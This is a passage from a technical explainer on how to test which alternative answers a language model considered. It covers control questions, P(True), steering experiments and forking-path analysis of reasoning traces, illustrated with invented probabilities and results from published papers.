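An alternative that drops in rank under one rewording may still be supported, because some formats make a model less likely to choose the right answer. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in the MMLU exam questions with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. Putting five or even 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this. A low probability for "none of the above" in that format therefore reveals more about how the model handles the phrase than about the question.

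The test can also support a wrong answer. Seattle is wrong but keeps a high probability under all four prompts. A common mistake is likely to remain as stable under rewording as a fact, so stability shows little more than that the answer doesn't depend on a particular phrasing. The rewordings must also keep the original meaning, since a prompt about "Washington's main city" would rightly favour Seattle.

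Gekhman and colleagues account for rewording by defining knowledge as the ranking score averaged over every way of asking the question. They didn't do this averaging in their experiment because scoring 1,000 answers per question took too much computation to repeat for each wording.

### Control questions

A control question is one to which the alternative is a wrong answer but which otherwise resembles the original. If the alternative is about as probable there, the original question has done little to bring it up. The tester divides the first probability by the second:

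$$R = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{control question})}$$

This resembles the PMI correction for answers that are likely whatever the prompt, but it uses a matched question instead of the neutral prompt. The table gives invented figures for two control questions, one about a different state and one about a different property of the same state.

| Token | Capital of Washington | Capital of Oregon | R | Largest city in Washington | R |
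|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.405 | 0.030 | 13.5 | 0.900 | 0.45 |
| Olympia | 0.331 | 0.020 | 16.6 | 0.010 | 33.1 |
| Tacoma | 0.055 | 0.050 | 1.1 | 0.030 | 1.8 |

Both controls are needed because each rules out a different city. The Oregon question rules out Tacoma, which the model seems to give for any capital in the region. Seattle passes that control with a ratio of 13.5, because the word "Washington" makes it more probable. The question about the largest city rules out Seattle, which is more than twice as probable there as in the original question. Only Olympia depends on both the state and the word "capital".

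The ratio can be large for a bad reason. If the model were certain that Oregon's capital is Salem and gave it 0.999, all other tokens would share 0.001, and nearly anything on the Washington list would have an impressive ratio. Comparing two alternatives with each other removes this effect:

$$\frac{R_{\text{Olympia}}}{R_{\text{Tacoma}}} = \frac{0.331/0.055}{0.020/0.050} \approx 15$$

Each fraction on the right now compares two tokens from the same list, so Salem's share cancels out.

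Often the alternative won't appear on the control list. The tester can then use the last listed token's probability as an upper bound and calculate a minimum ratio. If the last entry on the Oregon list had a probability of 0.004 and "Olympia" were missing, the ratio for "Olympia" would be at least 0.331/0.004, or about 83. Ratios between two tiny probabilities are less reliable, because rounding and variation between runs can change them a lot.

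### Asking the model to judge the alternative

The tester can also show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues wrote a prompt with the question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They measured the probability of "(A)", which they call P(True). Their models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used models without post-training.

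When the proposed answers came from multiple-choice tests, the largest model's P(True) was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1. The model had more trouble judging answers it had generated itself. For these, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie near its boundary between right and wrong, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had generated them. The difficulty with self-generated answers matters for top-N lists because their better entries are answers that the same model rates as plausible.

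Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement on short answers, but helped less with programs and worked mathematics problems. With these changes, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

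The five-answer version of the test can show the model which answer it samples most often. In the example that Kadavath and colleagues print, the model has to say whether James Monroe was the third US president, and Thomas Jefferson appears twice among the five suggestions. Agreement between P(True) and the answer probability is weaker evidence for an alternative if the prompt already contained samples drawn according to that probability. A tester could avoid this by listing each alternative once.

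Post-training may distort the score. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated on several tests, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration. They warned that more intensive reward training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

The newer results from Gekhman and colleagues support P(True) as the best of the simple scores. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the answer's probability did, with or without a correction for length, for all three models and all four kinds of question. Asking the model to write a score, for instance from 1 to 10, worked poorly. But P(True) was far from reliable on single questions. These are its values for the bus question, in which Gemma 2 9B had to name the producer of the Volvo B58:

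| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 |

P(True) is high for "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in 1,000 samples, and low for Stellantis. But it is also high for BMW, and it ties the best answer with a wrong one. The six values add up to about 4.1 because the model rates each answer separately and does not have to choose between Volvo and BMW. A high P(True) is therefore weak evidence for an answer until the tester has run the rival answers through the same prompt.

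Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. On trivia, these predictions separated questions a model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. The same classifier scored only 0.606 on Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Such a score might show whether a list is worth searching, but it can't pick out an alternative because it rates the question as a whole.

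### Repeating a candidate in the prompt

A list can be flat because the model lacks a fact or because many continuations are fine. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one right continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. They tried to tell these cases apart by putting each candidate in the prompt.

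The tester takes the top candidates from the list and builds a new prompt for each one: the original text, the candidate, a marker that separates documents, and the original text again. The model then produces a new next-token distribution for each prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues expected the model to copy the candidate as the answer if it lacked the fact, but to ignore the candidate if the text allowed several continuations. Their score was the lowest entropy among the new distributions.

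The first test of the idea used a small model trained on artificial questions. Half of the questions had one fixed answer, and the other half got a new random answer each time. As expected, the model ignored the planted answer for the random questions and copied it for the fixed ones, but it copied the planted answer whether it was right or wrong.

That result limits what the test can show about an alternative. If repeating "Tacoma" raises its probability from 0.055 to 0.9, the model's answer to this question is easy to change, and repeating "Olympia" might have worked just as well. The test gives some evidence about why the list is flat, but it has not been shown to favour the correct entry.

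For real text, Ahdritz and colleagues needed labels for the two kinds of uncertainty, so they used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was nearly certain of the next token, they counted the smaller one's doubt as a lack of knowledge. This is a rough standard, since the larger model may be wrong or ignorant too. Here are the AUROC scores, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Entropy of the original list | Repeated candidates |
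|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 0.52–0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 0.54–0.56 | 0.68–0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia, 70M to 1B | Pythia 12B | 0.54–0.60 | 0.53–0.54 |

The method beat entropy on the LLaMA models and failed on the Pythia models. It also depended heavily on the separator, a formatting token. On LLaMA 7B, it scored 0.68 with the usual separator and 0.56 without one, which is no better than the original entropy. The method therefore needs a trial run on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it for a new model.

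The model's internal state contains much more of this information than the test extracts. A linear classifier that read LLaMA 7B's internal state scored 0.94 on Wikipedia text, with the 30B model as the standard, and 0.82 on program code, which was not in its training data. Unlike the test with repeated candidates, the classifier has to be trained on labels from the larger model.

### Internal evidence

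Researchers with access to a model's internal state can look for an alternative before the model writes anything. If they find one, they also have to change its internal representation and see whether the output changes, because a model can carry information that it never uses.

Rhyme has been the main test case. Maar and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the next line with "rabbit". Components of its internal state that represented "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended on other rhymes such as "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a component for that word.

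This is good evidence that, at least in those poems, the model "considered" a word in the strongest sense, meaning that it represented the word in advance and the representation affected what it wrote. Maar and colleagues object that the study rests on a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce them.

Researchers tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its internal state at the end of lines with each rhyme, multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5, and added the result at one position. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one, except in the models that rhymed worst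 without steering.

The same method worked for short answers. The researchers paired nouns that take "a" with nouns that take "an" and steered the models from one noun to the other at the end of the question. This could change both the answer and the article before it. When "an" ranks near the top of a list, it may therefore reflect a later answer such as "elephant", which isn't in the list for that position. However, steering inserts the second answer, so its success doesn't show that the answer was already there as an alternative.

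Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion from models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Compared with later positions, this worked better in larger models, so the state did contain information about the rhyme. Then they ran each model on two couplets with different rhymes and copied the state at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma 3 27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, copying this state had almost no effect.

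Those models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and copying the state at that word did change their output. The two papers' findings are compatible, because Maar and colleagues also accept steering at that word as evidence of planning. But the rhyme has to match that word, so altering its state is close to altering the prompt. The line break is the better place to look for a plan, and only one of the open models used the information it held there. The 63% also comes from only five pairs of couplets, whose individual results were between 40% and 90%.

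These results don't justify conclusions about ordinary prose. When Ma and Rui trained their classifiers on general text, predictions of the word eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses from word frequency. Rhyme is a favourable case for such predictions because it has to be settled early for the line to work.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, offers a way of looking for candidates without training a classifier for each task. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the internal state affects the tokens that the model produces at that position and later, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix $J$. Applied to the state $h$ partway through the model, it gives

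$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W\,\text{norm}(Jh))$$

where "norm" rescales the vector and $W$ holds the stored vectors of all the tokens. The output is another ranked list of tokens, but it ranks words that the state tends to make the model write at some point, and not only the next one. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

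The paper also tested whether these representations matter by suppressing all of them. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A closer test for a single alternative is to swap the components for two words, using a technique the paper describes. If swapping the components for "Seattle" and "Olympia" changed the answer to match, that would be evidence that the model was using them.

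In a test relevant to forced continuation, the researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against a post-trained model's preferences, and the word "BUT" appeared in the internal list. So the state may contain an objection even when the text that follows smoothly defends the reply, and post-trained models may have some way of noticing words they wouldn't have chosen.

A word can rank high on the internal list without being a candidate answer, as "BUT" and "halfway" did. A word's absence is just as hard to interpret, because the method in its basic form covers only single-token words and would miss "Volvo Buses". The output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few it becomes a prediction of the next token. The paper describes the method as approximate and incomplete. Readouts exist for open models too, but the examples described here come from Claude,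 so it isn't clear how much the results vary between models.

### Reporting an alternative

A report on an alternative should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests:

1. Give the exact prompt, including any final space, and the position in the reply where the list was taken.
2. Name the model version and date, the temperature, the filters and the reasoning setting. State whether the probabilities come from before or after filtering, and how much they varied between identical requests.
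3. Give the length of the list and its coverage, with the rule for what counts as a valid answer.
4. Give the answer probability of both the alternative and the preferred answer. Say which wordings were added up and how much probability was left unassigned.
5. List every test, with its controls and its result, including the tests that the alternative failed and those that nobody ran.

For the invented model, the entry for Olympia might read: "We used temperature 1, no filters and a list of six tokens. Coverage was 0.811 (the four cities). After we followed the paths from all six tokens, Olympia's answer probability was 0.603, against 0.360 for the preferred answer, Seattle. The model retracted Olympia in 0 of 50 forced continuations, and Spokane in 30 of 50. Olympia's probability ranged from 0.331 to 0.450 under four wordings. Olympia was 16.6 times as probable for this question as for the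 capital of Oregon, and 33.1 times as probable as for the largest city in Washington. We did not test self-judgement, repeated candidates or internal state." Tacoma's entry would list the same tests and show that its probability changed 45-fold with the wording but hardly at all with the state named in the question.

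## Alternatives in answers that follow a reasoning trace

Most of the lists so far came from models that answered immediately. If a model writes a reasoning trace first, the list at its final answer depends on the trace as well as the question. The trace usually names the answer already, so the list mainly shows how likely the model is to repeat it.

### One list for each trace

Suppose the invented model now reasons before it chooses between A (Olympia) and B (Seattle). In 60% of its traces, it recalls that the state government sits in Olympia. After these traces, it gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01. In the other 40%, it assumes that the largest city is the capital, and the two figures are reversed. The probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is the average over all possible traces $r$:

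$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

$$P(B \mid x) = 0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.99 = 0.402$$

Someone who requests a single answer will probably see a list with A at 0.99 and B at 0.01. Those probabilities are accurate for that reasoning trace, but across traces the model answers B about 40% of the time. The difference in natural log probability between A and B is 4.6 on the list but only 0.4 across traces. A longer list wouldn't help, because B is already on it.

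In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and after that nearly all continuations gave Sara as the final answer. The model's confidence in its answer rose from about 40% at the first token to nearly 100% at the last.

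### Confidence after reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models the MMLU exam questions twice, once asking them to reply with only a letter and once asking them to think step by step first. All seven gave their chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the option was wrong.

The larger increase doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning favours mistakes. Models gave wrong options lower probabilities to begin with, which left more room for an increase. Models also got a partly different set of questions wrong with reasoning than without it.

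The expected calibration errors give a clearer comparison. The last two columns cover only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times:

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
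| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all questions, calibration improved for the two OpenAI models, probably because reasoning raised their accuracy by more than their confidence. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, its accuracy was unchanged, so only changes in the probabilities could affect its calibration error. The error on these questions rose for every model.

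The trace doesn't have to support the option the model chooses. One question asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The trace wrongly described a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but the model still chose it, correctly, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning. In another example, a coherent but mistaken trace led to a wrong option with a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. Fu and colleagues conclude that the final probability still carries some information, though two hand-picked examples can't show how much.

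Models seem to express their confidence in words more accurately when they reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on six datasets. In 33 of the 36 combinations, the models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of similar models without reasoning. It also became more accurate as the trace went on, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to behaviors such as trying other approaches and backtracking.

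The two findings are compatible. A model that writes "70%" after a trace full of false starts can take those false starts into account, while the probability of the final letter only has to reflect which letter is likely to follow the trace's conclusion.

### Finding where the answers part

The 40% in the invented example has to show up somewhere earlier in the text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues developed a method for finding the place, which they call Forking Paths Analysis:

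1. The model writes one complete reply with greedy decoding. The researchers save up to ten of the most probable tokens at every position.
2. At each position, they take every token with a probability of at least 5%, write it into the text, and sample 30 continuations from it.
3. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. At each position, they combine the answers into an outcome distribution, which gives more weight to the continuations of more probable tokens.
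5. A statistical test looks for positions where the outcome distribution changes abruptly.

This is forced continuation applied to every position instead of only the first. If $p_t(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $t$, and $s_{t,w}(a)$ is the share of its continuations that end in answer $a$, the outcome distribution is

$$o_t(a) = \sum_w p_t(w)\,s_{t,w}(a)$$

Suppose a trace has reached "The state government sits in", and the next token is "Olympia" with probability 0.6 or "Seattle" with probability 0.4. The final answer is Olympia in 29 of 30 continuations from "Olympia" and in 3 of 30 from "Seattle". The outcome probability of Olympia is then 0.6 × 29/30 + 0.4 × 3/30 = 0.62, and it rises to about 0.97 once the model has written "Olympia". This position is a fork because the choice of token greatly changes the outcome distribution. A choice between "sits" and "meets" would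 probably have left the distribution about the same.

The researchers also estimated how likely the original reply was to reach its end without the model sampling a token that would greatly change the outcome. If $h_t$ is the total probability of such tokens at position $t$, this chance of survival is

$$S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

The paper prints $1 - \prod_t h_t$, which is probably a misprint, because this value would rise along the text and the paper's curves fall. A 1% risk at each of 150 positions leaves a 22% chance of survival.

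These are the results for GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions for most of them:

| Task | Replies with at least one abrupt change | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (mathematics, multiple choice) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 26% |
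| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 27% |

The coin task has no abrupt changes but a low chance of survival because the first column shows changes along the reply the model wrote, while the second also counts risky tokens the model could have sampled but didn't.

Some forks were easy to understand. In a physics question, the model had just written an equation that gives the correct answer, 8.9. For the first digit of its answer, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The model chose "9" and ended with the wrong option, 9.8. The correct alternative ranked high at that position, but a few tokens later the final outcome was nearly certain.

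Other forks occurred at tokens that seem unimportant. In a mathematics problem whose answer is 21, the choice between an opening bracket and "by" determined whether the most likely final answer was $3,528 or $504. A reader who checked only the numbers in the trace would have missed this fork.

The paper's formula also weights each continuation by its own probability, which may exaggerate the differences between tokens. Sampling already produces probable texts more often, so this counts their probability twice. If the log probabilities of two continuations differ by 10, one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so a few of the 30 continuations could outweigh the rest.

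The method is also expensive. Each reply took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so the whole study cost roughly $500.

### Separating forks from noise

With 30 continuations per token, random variation can be large enough to look like a fork. If half of all continuations lead to an answer, the share in a sample of 30 is typically off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points in a sample of 200.

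In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the variation is real. They gave 100 exam questions to Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size. They resampled Llama at every token and the reasoning model at every sentence, with 200 continuations for each alternative. This took 1.77 billion tokens, or nearly 9 million per trace. For two questions, they drew 1,000 continuations.

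With that many samples, most of the fluctuations disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly, except for sharp changes at a few forks. The variation between samples also shrank with sample size almost exactly as chance predicts, so most tokens seem to have little effect on the final answer. This weakens the earlier paper's suggestion that models are often a single token away from a very different answer, though that paper's test for abrupt changes should have filtered out some of the noise.

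Neighbouring positions have similar outcome distributions, so Bigelow and colleagues could combine samples from them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, combining them worked as well as drawing 3.3 times as many samples. But it made the estimates slightly worse around the largest forks, which interest readers most. Checking every 16th token instead of every fourth also raised the average error near forks, from 0.067 to 0.159, which is about the level at which the researchers consider a fork missed.

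A flat list often reflects a choice of wording, which limits the value of searching only where the list is flat, even though that would take less computation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which split the probability without affecting the outcome. Its method therefore samples continuations from the candidates to see whether they lead to different answers.

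Resampling whole sentences is another way to save work. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with continuations in which the model wrote something different. They left out replacements that meant nearly the same thing, because these can't show whether the sentence mattered.

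The study also tested a shortcut, which was to stop the trace after each sentence and make the model answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effect on these immediate answers, but planning and backtracking sentences had the largest effect when the model could finish its reasoning. A plan may determine the result before the model has done the calculation, so an immediate answer at that point still looks like a guess. The shortcut then attributes the result to the calculation, even if the model would have done that calculation in nearly every continuation of the plan.

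The position of a fork can also affect accuracy. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) started new continuations at different points in the first 2,048 tokens of traces for competition mathematics problems. Some points led to substantially more correct answers than others. The most common tokens at the chosen points were variables, digits, brackets and operators.

### Predicting the outcome from internal states

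If a model's internal state contained the outcome distribution, researchers could read it without sampling thousands of continuations. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and ten mathematics questions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the outcome distribution at each token from the model's internal state at that token.

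They measured the error as the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The classifier's error was 0.11. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85, and assigning every answer the same probability gave 1.53. As a control, they trained a second classifier on the states of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the same text. This classifier's error was 0.19. Most of the information therefore seems to be available from the text, but Llama's own state appears to add some.

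The test positions seem to come from the same traces as the training positions. Since neighbouring positions usually have similar outcomes, a classifier could do well just by identifying which part of a trace a position came from. The control should have the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the difference between 0.11 and 0.19. But Gemma is a smaller model, and its states may represent the text in less detail.

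Zur and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by adding a vector to the model's internal state, the steering technique from the rhyme experiments. One question described a book sold at a 3% profit, but the model answered "3% loss". Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", but almost never worked afterwards. Across the positions in this trace, steering success correlated with the original probability of the correct answer (0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale). This suggests that a model is easier to steer while the alternative is still likely, but the evidence comes from only one trace.

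Simple classifiers gave a different result on much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, using questions the classifiers hadn't seen. Linear classifiers that read the state at one token predicted the final answer barely better than chance. Classifiers that could combine the states of all the tokens so far did much better.

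These classifiers also showed that the trace doesn't always determine the answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, they could often predict the final answer near the start of the trace. Forcing the model to answer at that point often gave the final answer too. Another language model that read only the trace couldn't predict the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved as the trace went on, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1.

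A final list with one answer at 99% can therefore arise in two ways. That answer may have been the most likely from the beginning, or several answers may have been likely until a step in the trace raised the probability of this one. Forcing the model to answer near the start of the trace can help tell these cases apart.

### Scoring the whole trace

Some methods use the distributions along a trace to estimate whether its answer is right, without looking for a particular alternative. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty changed over each trace. It fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces than in incorrect ones. A simple classifier based on such features predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on school mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on logic puzzles, depending on the model.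 On the puzzles, it was hardly better than guessing for some models. All five models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, proposed counting the tokens at which two models disagree. One model writes the trace, and a second, usually smaller, model reads it and produces its own next-token distribution at every position. The disagreement between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

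$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' next-token distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no tokens. If one model gives Olympia 0.9 and Seattle 0.1, and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.53. A token counts as divergent if this value exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.50 for Qwen2.5 models and 0.60 for Qwen3.

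The confidence score starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each divergent token, down to a minimum of 0.05. A trace with three divergent tokens gets 0.68. A second version uses the average probability $c$ of the tokens in the trace and the count $m$:

$$\text{confidence} = c^{\,m+4}$$

Li and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of mathematics problems. The average calibration error was 13.0 percentage points for the count alone and 13.2 for the second version. Three standard scores based on the probabilities or entropies of all tokens had errors of 32.7 to 42.4, and asking the model to state its confidence gave an error of 35.0.

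These errors don't seem to have been measured on the models' normal mix of right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B got 76.1% of one problem set right, so even 100% confidence in every answer would be only 24 points too high, but the paper reports an error of 45.3 for the average token probability. On a harder set, where the model got only 12.6% right, the error was almost the same, at 44.7. Both figures would make sense if half the answers in each test sample were right, and the paper says that it drew repeated subsamples. On such samples, a score that was always 0.5 would have no calibration error, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

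AUROC is more informative here because it doesn't depend on the share of right answers. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.753, only slightly better than the standard scores at 0.727 to 0.738. Combining the count with the average probability gave 0.808. So counting divergent tokens adds information about whether an answer is right, but much less than the calibration errors suggest. The count doesn't show which other answer the model might have reached, or whether a different token at any of those positions would have led to it.

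### When the provider withholds the trace or its probabilities

Many hosted reasoning models don't return top-N lists, and some don't return the trace either. If the trace is visible and the service lets users supply the beginning of one, users can still resample it sentence by sentence, because resampling requires only text. They won't know the probabilities of the alternatives, but they can count how often each answer follows.

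If users can read the trace but not restart it, they can have other models read it. Li and colleagues did this with traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, using two Qwen2.5 models to find the divergent tokens. These are the results for the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, on traces in which DeepSeek also stated its confidence:

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 40.8 | 0.855 |
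| Count of divergent tokens | 13.5 | 0.671 |
| Both combined | 6.3 | 0.858 |

The count was much worse than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding it to the stated confidence hardly improved this and mostly lowered scores that were too high. The count also measures how two other models disagree about the text, which may have little to do with DeepSeek's own alternatives.

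If the trace is hidden, the remaining option is to request the full answer many times. Agreement between the answers can partly replace token probabilities. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which evaluates the reasoning in a model's most confident traces, found that measuring confidence by agreement alone produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.80 with its usual ones.

For the invented model, 100 requests would return about 60 As and 40 Bs, give or take five. The sample would show the alternative that the final list doesn't, provided that answer is common enough to appear. But it wouldn't show where in the trace the answer was settled. One model's traces might settle on Olympia or Seattle in the first sentence and then argue for that city, while another's might compare both cities until the last line. Both models could return 60 As and 40 Bs, so telling them apart would require access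 to the traces.
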